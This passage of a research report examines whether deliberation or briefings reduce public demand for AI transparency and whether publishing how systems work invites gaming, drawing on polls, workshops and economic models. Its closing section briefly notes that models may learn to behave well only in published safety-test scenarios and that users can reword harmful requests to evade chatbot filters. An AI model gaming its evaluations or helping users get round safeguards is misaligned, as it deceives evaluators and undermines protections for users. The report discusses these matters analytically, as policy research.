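| Gap needed if earlier answers predict later ones fairly well | 6.7 points | 13.3 points |

The thresholds in the second row apply to the measured gap, which will be larger or smaller than the true effect by chance. If deliberation lowered national support by 8.3 points, about half of all such polls would fail to detect the drop. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected. In Colorado, that means a swing of nearly a quarter of the population.

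A poll can produce a more precise estimate by using each person's earlier answers. Much of the variation in final answers comes from differences that existed before the poll, and researchers can remove the part that the first survey predicts. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is *r*, this adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *r*²). The last row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.6, which cuts the threshold by a fifth. A cruder method, subtracting each person's first answer from their second, multiplies the standard error by √[2(1 − *r*)], so it makes the estimate less precise if the correlation is below 0.5.

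Other features of a real poll raise these thresholds. The formula treats participants as independent, but people who spend a day in the same small group influence one another, and one persuasive member can move the whole group. Weighting the sample to match the population usually adds noise too. In a poll with many questions, some results will also look significant by chance. With 38 proposals, as in the 2023 forum, about two would pass the 5% test even if deliberation changed nothing.

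American support for a notice at every reply fell by 14.5 points. A fall of that size would probably show up in the national groups but would not reach the simple threshold in Colorado, so finding no significant change in the Colorado participants' views on explanation would be weak evidence that their views had stayed the same.

### Do people ask for less because they worry less?

Deliberation could reduce the demand for disclosure without persuading anyone that disclosure is a bad idea. Somebody who suspects that a welfare agency's software is unfair may want to see how it works, but she may stop asking once she hears what it does and finds it reasonable.

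Why people stop demanding disclosure matters for policy. Those who have merely stopped worrying about the software may want the details again after the first scandal, while those who have concluded that publishing them would help cheats will still have a reason to oppose disclosure.

A Norwegian experiment supports the first step in this explanation. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) reports two deliberative polls held in June and September 2022, with 118 participants and 89 controls. The participants considered whether the government should use AI to decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole.

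Participants rated their support from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). Average support rose from 4.3 to 5.2 for both refugee settlement and sick leave. For parole, it rose from 3.6 to 4.5, moving from slight opposition to slight support. Support among the controls hardly changed. Subtracting their changes leaves gains of about 0.9 points for refugee settlement, 0.8 for sick leave and 1.0 for parole.

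These are large shifts for one day of discussion. The participants were better educated than Norwegians generally (61% had higher education, compared with 36% of the people the researchers had sampled). But the controls were volunteers too, and weighting the results to match the population by age, sex and county made almost no difference.

The study doesn't test whether people who become more supportive of AI also demand less disclosure. The questions behind these results covered what participants knew and whether they supported each use of AI, but not what they thought the government should disclose. A participant who became more supportive of AI in parole decisions might have stopped caring about explanations, or might have supported it only because she expected prisoners to receive them.

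Results from the 2023 chatbot forum mostly contradict the explanation that people demand less disclosure when they worry less about AI. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by four to nine points in all four countries. By that explanation, support for using people's chats without their knowledge should also have risen, but it fell by seven to eleven points.

The wearables forum had similar results. The share of American participants who were positive about AI's effect on their lives rose from 38% to 47%, while support for having no rules on AI glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%.

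People can also become more positive about AI in general while worrying more about particular faults. In the 2023 forum, the share who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than eleven points in Spain and the US. Agreement that chatbots raise privacy concerns rose by nearly ten points in Germany. A participant who has learned that chatbots are useful but store what she types has good reason to want access to them along with a disclosure notice.

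Reassurance may still have some effect. Of the four countries, Spain had the largest rise in positive views of AI, the largest fall in support for notices at every reply, and the smallest fall in support for the secret use of past chats. Brazil was at the opposite extreme on all three measures. This pattern is consistent with reassurance weakening the demand for disclosure without eliminating it. But four countries are far too few to establish such an effect, and Spain and Brazil differ in many other ways.

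A better test would use individual answers. If reduced worry explains a retreat, the people whose worries fell most should be the ones who stopped asking for disclosure. Researchers could check this with any poll that asked the same people about both, though they would still need to rule out that something else, such as trust in the panel's experts, changed both answers.

### Who chose the questions and the briefing

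Meta had a commercial interest in the 2023 results. It helped run the forum and chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta as partners in the agents forum. Stanford's lab also has a stake in these partnerships, since it promotes deliberative polling and planned a larger industry forum for 2026.

As precautions, the organisers had an advisory committee check the 2023 briefing materials, which set out arguments for and against each proposal, and used software to moderate the discussions so that no company employee had to. For the agents forum, the reviewers included the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions.

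Some of these safeguards are less independent than they look. The 2023 committee also supplied many of the experts who answered participants' questions, so a blind spot shared by its members could affect both the briefing and the panels. One reviewer for the agents forum, the Collective Intelligence Project, had also advised the event, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. At the wearables forum, 20% of American participants agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

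Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has criticised Meta in public. Her article *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) cited reporting on the company's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that a few people make such rules behind closed doors. It appeared two months before the lab's next forum with Meta. The article makes it harder to believe that Meta controls what the lab says, though an independent researcher can still approve a lopsided briefing.

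A control group can't show whether a briefing was slanted, because the controls never see it. Subtracting their answers shows how the whole event affected people's opinions, including the effect of any slant in the briefing. To isolate that effect, organisers would have to give randomly chosen participants different briefings, such as one written by company lawyers and another by consumer advocates, and compare the results. Hewitt and colleagues use the 2023 forum's results as part of their standard for judging how AI models influence people's views, so any slant in the forum's briefing would also affect that standard.

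Corporate bias is unlikely to explain the results on the questions the forums did ask. Support for companies secretly using people's conversations fell in every country, and a company that wanted to use those conversations freely would be unlikely to design a briefing to turn people against it. If Meta's involvement affected that answer, it probably made the fall smaller.

A more serious concern is that none of the 12 topics on the 2023 agenda, which included notices, personal data and romance, covered what a company should publish about its models. A notice that says "you are talking to a bot" costs a company little, while publishing failed safety tests could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. A fair briefing on publishing those tests would have to include the companies' arguments about misuse and trade secrets. The participants who kept demanding notices had no occasion to hear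 those arguments.

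## Do briefings and technical knowledge lower the demand?

Most Americans who heard that disclosure could expose companies' secrets still supported it, and a panel at a Swiss hospital wanted about as much transparency after a technical briefing as before. Neither result rules out a modest drop in demand, because the American researchers didn't ask for people's views before briefing them and the hospital panel was tiny.

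### Support after hearing both sides

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an informed survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, presented part of the companies' case for secrecy to 1,202 US adults. The online survey ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025 and took about 20 minutes to complete.

The proposal would require AI companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained a program. They would summarise the training data and describe how they got it, leaving out sensitive details about individuals. Officials could then trace faults in programs that help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical cover, and check whether a company had broken privacy law.

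Respondents rated four arguments, in this order:

| Argument | Found it convincing |
|---|---|
| For: tests cover only some of a program's outputs, so officials need to see the data and programming behind them | 78% |
| Against: the government could leak the information and expose intellectual property | 59% |
| For: without access, officials may never learn that a company collected data illegally | 80% |
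| Against: officials who suspect wrongdoing should have to persuade a judge first | 66% |

Afterwards, 74% favoured the rule and 26% opposed it. Since 59% found the leak argument convincing, at least 33% of respondents must have found it convincing and still favoured the rule. They seem to have thought that the benefits of disclosure outweighed a real risk of leaks.

The same people readily called other arguments convincing, though. Between 59% and 69% said so of each of five arguments against making AI programs pass a test before release, and the leak argument did no better than the weakest of these. It also combined several claims, including that the government suffers many data breaches and that a program's workings don't matter if it works. Someone could find it convincing because they distrust government computers, without caring about trade secrets.

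Some of the support was lukewarm. On a 0-to-10 acceptability scale, 65% rated the rule above the midpoint, which the survey labelled "just tolerable". So at least nine of the 74 percentage points of support came from people who found the rule tolerable at best.

According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side of the debate reviewed the materials to ensure that the arguments were the strongest ones being made. They may have been the strongest arguments against this particular rule, but it required only that the government receive a summary. Respondents did not read that people might game a system once they knew how it worked, or that criminals might exploit published details of a dangerous model. The result is good evidence that a warning about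 leaks doesn't turn most Americans against a limited disclosure to officials. It is not strong evidence of how they would react to a frontier developer publishing its weights.

### Did the briefing change anyone's mind?

The survey asked about disclosure only once, so we cannot tell from the 74% whether the briefing raised or lowered support. An earlier wave gives some idea of how stable the informed view is. The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) used the same proposal and arguments in February 2024 and found that 60% thought the leak argument convincing and 72% favoured disclosure. Support for disclosure was about two points higher in 2025, but that difference could easily be chance, and the earlier sample contained only registered voters.

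Overall support stayed steady, but Republican support for disclosure rose from 67% to 77% while Democratic support fell from 81% to 76%. Support for testing and audits also rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so a plausible explanation is that people are more willing to let a government run by their own party look inside companies. If so, part of the demand for transparency depends on who would receive the information, and teaching people about AI would not change that.

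A third survey allows a rough comparison with people who read no arguments. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Program for Public Consultation described several of the same proposals to a national sample in a sentence or two and asked for their opinion immediately.

| Share in favour | February 2024, with arguments | July–August 2025, with arguments | February 2026, without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
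| Telling the government how an AI was trained | 72% | 74% | No figure released |
| Testing AI programs before use | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of programs in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |

If hearing the arguments eroded support, the last column should contain the highest figures. For testing and audits it contains the lowest. (Audits are a weaker comparison, because even in the earlier waves respondents read no arguments specifically about them.)

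Deepfake labels, a form of disclosure that tells viewers AI made an image, are the exception. Support was six points lower in 2025, among people who had read the case against labels, than in 2026, among people who had not. The case argued that compulsory labels restrict free expression and that viewers would trust any fake whose label somebody had removed, and 57% found it convincing. The gap is bigger than sampling error would usually produce, so some people may have dropped their support after reading about the drawbacks. But the two surveys also described the rule differently, and people may have seen more deepfakes by 2026.

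In 2024 the researchers randomly divided their 3,610 respondents into three groups and skipped the disclosure question for one of them. They could have properly tested the effect of the question's four arguments by asking that group the question without them. This would have compared about 1,200 people who had not read the arguments with about 2,400 who had. The comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4.4 percentage points, by the simple formula for two independent groups.

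### A before-and-after test in a hospital

Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, asked the same questions before and after a briefing. They ran six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals. They chose 31 participants from 44 applicants, including 11 health professionals, four software developers, four patient representatives and three medical students. Between 20 and 29 people came to each session.

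In the third workshop, participants considered five uses of AI, from a public chatbot that answers questions about symptoms to a system that recommends treatment. For each use, they rated 18 kinds of transparency, such as documentation of the training data, a statement of how confident the model is, or the right to have a human review a decision. They gave the minimum level of each kind, from 1 to 10, that they would need to accept that use.

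The fourth workshop began with a briefing of up to 20 minutes. It covered why many models are "black boxes", how researchers try to explain their outputs, how they build models that are easier to interpret, and the limits of each method. Participants then rated everything again.

In Geneva, the average ratings for the five uses rose by about 0.1 to 0.2 points after the briefing. If learning how unreliable explanations can be had made people stop asking for them, the ratings should have fallen. Ratings rose for 16 of the 18 kinds of transparency, and the largest rise, 0.64 points, was for concrete examples of what a system can and cannot do. The rating for explaining the factors behind a decision, which the briefing might have been expected to lower most, rose by only 0.04 points.

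With so few people, however, a real fall could have gone unnoticed. Participants disagreed widely, and the standard deviation of their ratings was mostly between 2 and 4 points. Suppose that 23 people rated an item both times, that the standard deviation was 3, and that the correlation between each person's two ratings was 0.6. The 95% margin of error on the average change is then

2.07 × 3 × √[2(1 − 0.6)] / √23 ≈ 1.2 points,

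where 2.07 is the multiplier for a sample of that size. A measured rise of 0.2 would be compatible with anything from a true fall of 1.0 to a true rise of 1.4.

Averages over all 18 items are steadier, because a person's unusual answers to single items partly cancel out. If the standard deviation of those personal averages were 1.5, the margin would shrink to 0.6. The results would still be compatible with a fall of 0.4 points, about a third of the gap between what participants required of the public chatbot (6.5) and of the treatment system (7.7).

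It is unclear how many people gave both ratings. The later averages cover 27 participants, but four of the panel's members joined only at the fourth workshop. Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe their comparison as matched, which should exclude these newcomers. If the printed averages include the four newcomers, and each rated everything one point higher than the other participants, they would have raised the average by about 0.15 points, as much as the whole reported shift.

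The participants had volunteered for six workshops on AI, and everyone who answered the first questionnaire had already used AI. A briefing may teach such people less than it would teach the average patient. A bigger panel of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not make the participants more typical. There was also no control group to show whether ratings change when people simply repeat the exercise.

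Bjelogrlic and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, the self-selection and the very short briefing, and they decline to interpret the shifts as a genuine change. Yet later in the paper they write that participants' appetite for transparency "grew rather than shrank" with technical understanding, which their figures don't support. It is safer to conclude that a 20-minute briefing on the limits of explanations did not make demand for them collapse.

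Participants' reasons for trusting AI seemed to shift over the workshops. At the start they stressed knowing an answer's sources and being told that AI was in use. In the final questionnaire they talked more about audits, traceable records and human oversight. Only 22 people answered at the end, down from 29, so the shift may partly reflect who stayed. But it looks as if demand moved from notices for patients towards checks by specialists, a change that a single question about "more transparency" would miss.

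Nobody had to accept a slower or less accurate system in exchange for giving a higher rating, either. In the last workshop, after a session with lawyers, the panel voted on concrete measures and rejected one that would have recorded AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan, although 60% had earlier called it essential to inform people when AI is used. The paper does not explain the rejection, but the vote shows that people can keep a general demand for disclosure while rejecting a particular way of meeting it, as the chatbot forum's participants did with constant notices.

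### Do people who know more want less?

In the 2025 Maryland survey, 92% of people with postgraduate degrees favoured disclosure of how an AI was trained, compared with 69% of those with a high-school education or less. If informed people lost interest in transparency, one would expect lower support among the more educated group.

Postgraduates were also 18 points more supportive of both testing and audits, so they seem to favour regulating AI in general, and most of this gap is not specific to disclosure. Income may explain some of it too, since support for disclosure was 70% among people earning under $30,000 and 81% among those earning over $150,000. Everybody had read the same arguments before answering, so the gap could have existed already, or the briefing could have widened it if people with more schooling were more likely to be persuaded by the case for disclosure.

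Education is also a poor stand-in for knowledge of AI. A historian with a doctorate may know less about language models than a teenager who builds them for fun. Surveys measure knowledge more directly by testing people on facts or by asking how well informed they feel, and the two methods can give different results.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 and tested their knowledge of AI with three factual questions. Respondents had to recognise face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI. About 23% got all three right.

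The study's main experiment was about whether regulation should put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies should write the rules, and whether the rules should be national or international. Disclosure was not one of the options. A separate analysis predicted how strongly people agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. Holding education, income, occupation, politics and several other characteristics constant, people who got every factual question right rated their agreement 0.26 points higher than the rest. People with high education rated theirs 0.66 points higher than those with low education. Occupation made no significant difference.

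An effect of 0.26 is small, about a sixth of the standard deviation in people's answers. It may understate the effect of knowledge, because the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was. If learning about AI makes people more worried, and worry makes them want rules, that part of the effect would not appear in the 0.26. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this analysis in advance and label it exploratory.

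More importantly, a person can want AI regulated without wanting companies to disclose more. She might prefer a ban on some uses, or a licensing agency that works behind closed doors. Lundgren and Tallberg's other results show that people can support one aspect of regulation more strongly than another. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favored government authority over AI more than others did, but they put less weight on safety relative to innovation. The study therefore makes it less likely that knowledge turns people against oversight, but it doesn't show how knowledge affects the demand for disclosure.

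Feeling informed about AI is different from being briefed on it or having technical knowledge. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, which asked how well informed they felt about AI and whether there should be legal requirements for it. People who were interested in AI or searched for information were more likely to have heard of the EU's planned AI law. Support for legal requirements depended mainly on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's rules were adequate.

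People can also feel they know less about AI as they learn more about it. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), researchers asked people about AI after they had rated texts from a public debate, and again after revealing AI's part in producing them. Before the reveal, participants mostly supported using AI in debates if its use was explicit and people knew how the system had been developed. Those who changed their minds afterwards tended to feel less familiar with AI, think better of its use in debates, and see more need for regulation. This combination of a better opinion of AI and a stronger wish for rules is another small piece of evidence against the idea that reassured people stop asking for safeguards.

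### What AI researchers want released

If technical knowledge made people content with secrecy, AI researchers should be the most content. Occupational categories like Lundgren and Tallberg's are too broad to test this, because they group AI engineers with dentists.

A survey of music-technology researchers comes closer. *MusGO* (2025), which presents a framework for judging how open music-generating AI is, reports their views on what an open model should include. About 79% fully agreed that it should include the model's weights, and 78% fully agreed that it should include the source code. For training data, 67% fully agreed and another 30% agreed somewhat. Only 55% fully agreed on a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose and limits, and 15% disagreed.

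These researchers were clearly still interested in openness, but the question was what "open" should mean, not what the law should require of companies. A researcher could think that an open model must come with its weights and also that companies should be free to build closed models.

The answers suggest that a person's job affects what kind of transparency they value. Music researchers cared most about things they could run, inspect and build on. In Geneva, where most participants were not programmers, 84% called human review of a decision essential, while 24% said the same of a description of how the model generally works. The two groups answered different questions, so the figures aren't comparable, but the contrast makes sense because weights are useful to someone who can run them, while a patient with a doubtful diagnosis needs a person to review it.

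### Why correlations can't settle it

People who know more about AI differ from other people in many ways, and any of those differences might explain their views. Suppose a machine learning course lowers support for disclosure from 97% to 92% among the postgraduates who take it, while support among people with less schooling stays at 69%. A survey taken afterwards would find more support for disclosure in the better-informed group, even though the course had lowered that group's support.

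Causation can also run the other way, because someone who already worries about AI has a reason to read about it and will then do well on a knowledge test. Cremaschi and colleagues' analysis cannot rule this out, because it allows exposure to information to influence views on regulation but not the reverse.

The standard solution is to give information to some people at random and compare them with the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports experiments in which some participants read about deceptive uses of AI in elections. In one experiment, 38% of those participants supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of the control group. They also wanted stricter oversight of AI in elections. A short text can evidently shift opinion on AI by nine points. But this text described harms done with AI and the questions were about restrictions,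 so a fall in support would have been surprising.

The experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) deals more directly with transparency. Participants considered AI for tax, welfare or bail decisions. Some read only about the benefits, while others also read a paragraph about how opaque such systems can be. The researchers expected the added paragraph to reduce people's trust in government, sense of control and support for using AI. Those outcomes show whether opacity puts people off AI, but not whether they want the systems opened up.

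In both experiments, researchers told people about problems with AI. Testing whether information can reduce demand for transparency would require telling a randomly chosen group about problems with disclosure itself, such as job applicants tailoring their CVs to a hiring program.

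## Does publishing how a system works let people game it?

Publishing how a system works lets people game it if they can easily change what the system measures without changing what it is meant to predict. Many disclosures don't make this possible, and some encourage people to improve in ways that make the system's decisions better. Organisations still cite gaming to defend very broad secrecy. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), New York City officials keep the details of a school admissions lottery from parents partly to prevent gaming.

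Gaming means changing one's behaviour or data to get a better result from a system without changing what the system is meant to measure. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) imagine a program that estimates people's health from their food purchases and fitness trackers. Somebody could game it by buying carrots he never eats and strapping the tracker to his dog, which would improve the estimate but not his health. Starting to exercise would not be gaming, because it would improve his health as well as the estimate.

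### How a published signal stops working

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on a signal, something it can observe that tends to go with repayment. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 600 would repay. The lender has noticed that 80% of people who repay make monthly deposits into a savings account, compared with 20% of people who don't repay. It approves everyone who makes these deposits and rejects everyone else, but keeps this rule secret. It therefore approves 480 people who will repay and 80 who won't, so about 86% of the 560 approved applicants repay.

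Then the lender publishes its rule. Half of the people without the signal start moving the same £100 in and out of a savings account every month, which costs them almost nothing. Of these 220 people, 60 will repay a loan and 160 won't. The lender now approves 780 people, and only 69% of them repay. If everybody copied the trick, it would approve all 1,000 and 60% would repay, as if it had no rule.

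Suppose instead that the same 220 people really save, and their savings cover a bad month, so all 160 would-be defaulters repay. Then 90% of the 780 approved applicants repay, a higher share than under the secret rule.

| | Approved | Repay | Share who repay | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rule | 560 | 480 | 86% | 120 |
| Published, and half of the rest fake the signal | 780 | 540 | 69% | 60 |
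| Published, and half of the rest really save | 780 | 700 | 90% | 60 |
| Published, and only good applicants can afford the signal | 620 | 540 | 87% | 60 |

In the last row, the deposits have to stay in the account, and only people who would have repaid anyway can manage that. Half of the 120 good applicants without the signal acquire it, and no bad ones do. The signal now identifies good borrowers slightly more accurately, even though nobody has become a better borrower.

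Real applicants would be a mixture. Publishing the rule would lower the repayment rate unless at least 129 of the 160 would-be defaulters repaid their loans instead. A lender that expects mostly fake deposits therefore has good reason to keep this rule secret.

Even the fakers include 60 people whom the secret rule had wrongly refused. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) calls this kind of response error correction and counts it as a benefit of disclosure. But in the example, the lender also makes 160 bad loans. It would break even on the change only if a good loan earned about 2.7 times as much as a bad one lost, and lenders usually lose far more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan.

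### What happened when people learned the rules

Gaming did clear harm in Colombia, where the government used a score to decide which households qualified for welfare programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that scores suddenly bunched at the eligibility threshold when local officials received the formula. The bunching was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using welfare to win votes. The manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget, according to a summary in Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*.

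Local officials, not the general public, had received the formula, so restricting disclosure to officials is no protection if they have a motive to cheat. The Colombian government later kept the algorithm for another welfare programme confidential, arguing that people would cheat if they knew how it worked and that disclosure would cause a macroeconomic crisis. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University objects that this secrecy makes the system hard to challenge.

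Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how much disclosing a rule weakens its predictions, in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Some lenders in developing countries set credit limits using data on how people use their phones. The researchers built an app that collected similar data, and offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. They varied how much participants knew about the rule behind the guess. When participants knew the rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by an average of 23%.

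The researchers then tried to design a rule that would still work once it was published. They paid people to change particular habits and used the results to estimate how hard each habit was to fake. People found it easier to change how much they called and texted others than how much others contacted them. They also found it easier to change the average length of their calls than how much the length varied. A model that took this difficulty into account lost only about 8% of its performance when people knew the rule.

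Transparency made the system in Kenya work less well, but better design removed most of that loss. The experiment was also a hard test, because the researchers paid people to fool the app, and participants could fake signs of wealth by sending more texts without becoming any richer.

Borrowers who learn their credit scores can improve them. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, some of whom received emails saying they could look up their FICO score, a widely used American credit score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. The average rise was only 0.7 points, according to Quartz's *How to improve your FICO credit score by using email*, partly because few people opened the emails. Among those who checked their score, the rise was 8.2 points.

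Lenders want borrowers to pay on time, so these borrowers weren't gaming the system. But the messages gave people access only to their own scores, not to the formula, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the company published the full formula.

### What the theory adds

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. A school could use this to choose pupils, but parents who found out could fill an attic with unread books.

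The paper treats the problem as a game in which the school publishes its rule and then each family decides whether to change anything. Acceptance is worth +1 to a family and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, and a family will do it if it costs less than that. The school wants a rule that still selects the right pupils after the families have responded.

Sometimes the school can correct for gaming by raising its threshold. Suppose it wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04 on the same scale. A family will then buy up to 49 books, because the fiftieth would bring the total cost to 2. If the school publishes a threshold of 149, a family with 100 books will buy 49 more, while a family with 99 would need 50 and so won't buy any. The school can therefore publish its rule and still admit exactly the pupils it wanted.

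Under this solution, families who already deserved a place may have to buy 49 useless books. It also assumes that books are equally affordable for everyone, but a rich family could start with far fewer than 100 and still get in. Hardt and colleagues prove that for some patterns of cost, no efficient method can find a rule close to the best one, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They accept that some systems may need secrecy to work well, but they don't consider it a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

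Publication can also make an organisation better off. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, model a firm that wants to hire talented people and uses two signals. The first, such as a training course, makes people better at the job, while the second, such as a hobby, is only more common among talented people. When the firm keeps its rule secret, talented applicants don't need much training, because their hobby already sets them apart.

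After the firm publishes the rule, everyone claims the hobby, so it no longer helps the firm identify talented applicants. Talented applicants now have to train harder to stand out. If training is much easier for them than for others, only they will do it, and the firm can tell who they are. If it is only slightly easier, the others train too. The firm then can't tell the two groups apart, but it may still gain because everyone it hires is better at the job.

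The applicants pay for all this training. In most cases where the firm in the model prefers to publish, applicants would prefer secrecy, and vice versa. An applicant who understood this might oppose disclosure even if she weren't worried about cheats, because she would have to pay for training to keep up with other applicants. The model also implies that some firms that keep their systems secret for fear of gaming may be acting against their own interests.

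These models assume that people respond to a published rule perfectly rationally. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) presents evidence from user studies that people misjudge how much weight a system gives to each feature. They may then put too much effort into one feature and too little into another, which can leave the firm better or worse off than if everyone had responded rationally. A lender that published its exact formula could still see a lot of clumsy gaming and some wasted attempts at real improvement.

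### When is gaming likely?

Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations exaggerate the threat. In their 2026 article they give four conditions, all of which must hold before a disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming:

1. The signal is only loosely tied to what the organisation really wants to know.
2. The disclosure is about something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than a better decision is worth.
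4. The change gets them a better result without making them more deserving of it.

A lot of useful information doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a parole board uses a program that predicts whether a prisoner will be rearrested. Prisoners can't change what the designers chose to predict, so publishing that choice gives them nothing to exploit. But it lets the public object that rearrest is a poor substitute for violent crime, which is what the board cares about. The same goes for the sources of the training data.

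An organisation can also often list the features it uses without letting people game the system, if it doesn't publish their exact weights. Cofone and Strandburg point out that Canadian banks disclose how they assess mortgage applicants. The main features are income, employment and liquid assets, which are hard to fake.

They also argue that complexity protects a system, because an applicant facing a formula with hundreds of features won't know which combination to change. This argument is probably weaker now that an applicant can ask an AI model to write a hundred versions of her CV. If the employer has published the whole scoring program, and not just a list of features, she can run every version through it and submit the one that scores highest.

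Bambauer and Zarsky take the threat more seriously, because they think gaming is everywhere and usually makes decisions less accurate. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as gaming. They include people who start using credit cards, and pay them off, only to build a credit history before buying a home. Cofone and Strandburg regard somebody who pays her debts on time to raise her score as a better borrower, whatever her motive. The loan example shows how much this difference matters, since the same 220 people with the same new deposits can have a repayment rate of either 69% or 90%.

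Bambauer and Zarsky expect richer and better-educated people to be better at gaming systems in general, because it takes time, information and money. Publication might therefore help them most, which can be an argument for secrecy. But they are also the people most able to pay a consultant to work out a secret rule, and publication would give everyone else the same information for free.

An organisation may also keep a rule secret to hide bias or its reliance on a cheap, unreliable signal. Cofone and Strandburg therefore want organisations to disclose their error rates for each social group. If one group suffers many more errors, the law should require the organisation to disclose more unless it can justify the difference. Details that people could exploit can go to an auditor instead of the public.

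Error rates are a good place to start because they are hard to exploit. In the loan example, people who learn that the secret rule refuses 120 of the 600 good applicants can see how crude the rule is, but they get no hint about savings accounts. But a real lender wouldn't know this number, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. To estimate it, the lender would have to approve a few of them at random and see whether they repaid, and some of those loans would go bad.

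### Test questions and safeguards for frontier models

A frontier model's test score is also a signal. Evaluators use a limited set of questions to estimate how well the model would do on others of the same kind. But developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, which may include the test questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model can then learn the answers without getting better at working them out.

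Suppose a model can work out half of all questions of a certain kind, and has also memorised the answers to 30% of a published test. It gets those 30% right, plus half of the remaining 70%, for a score of 65%. This is 15 points higher than it would have scored without memorising any answers.

Test questions can end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating. People discuss the questions on forums and translate them, and a filter that removes only exact copies will miss that material. Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as intentional, so accidental contamination falls outside their definition, but it makes the score just as misleading.

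Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same difficulty. The model in the example would score about 50% on them. With 200 questions in each set, the 15-point gap would be about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. With 50 in each, it would be only about one and a half, so evaluators could easily miss the problem.

Publishing a safety test can also make it less reliable. If an evaluator publishes the exact scenarios it uses to test for dangerous behavior, later models may learn to behave well in those scenarios without becoming any safer in others.

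The risk of gaming is a good reason to keep test questions private. A lender hides its rule from the applicants it is judging. When a model is being judged, its developer is in the applicant's position, and a developer that hides its own test questions from the public can still train on them. Secrecy therefore prevents gaming only if an independent evaluator holds the questions and the developer can't reuse them.

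Contamination doesn't justify withholding safety-test results. In Verasight's poll, 89% of Americans favoured publishing them, and developers can do that without making the tests unusable if they leave out the questions. They can also describe what a test covers and how they marked it. But if the questions stay private, outsiders can't spot a badly worded question or a wrong answer key. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing a sample of the questions, and by releasing the rest when it retires the test.

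Safeguards against misuse are a harder case for disclosure, because all four of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions are likely to hold. A filter that screens requests to a chatbot has to infer a user's purpose from her words, which are only a loose signal of it. She can easily reword a harmful request without changing its purpose, and she can try again within seconds. A developer therefore has a strong case for not publishing the exact criteria its filters use.

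The case for secrecy is weaker for more general facts. A developer can say that a safeguard exists, what kinds of harm it is meant to prevent, and how often it failed in tests, though a detailed breakdown of failures might show people its weakest point. Secrecy is also unlikely to last. Hardt and colleagues' warning that outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions applies especially to a chatbot, because anyone can send it requests and see which ones it refuses. If a safeguard works only while its design is secret, a regulator or auditor needs to know that before the secret gets out.

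### Do members of the public give gaming as a reason?

No lay participant in the juries, polls and workshops described so far is recorded as wanting less disclosure because people might game a system. Those who raised the problem were professionals at the ICO's roundtables.

The idea is familiar. Björkegren and his co-authors cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which one of the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a bigger loan. They also found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". But people who look up such advice want a better decision for themselves. Someone who has just been refused a loan may want to know the rule so that she can change the outcome, and she has little reason to worry about the lender.

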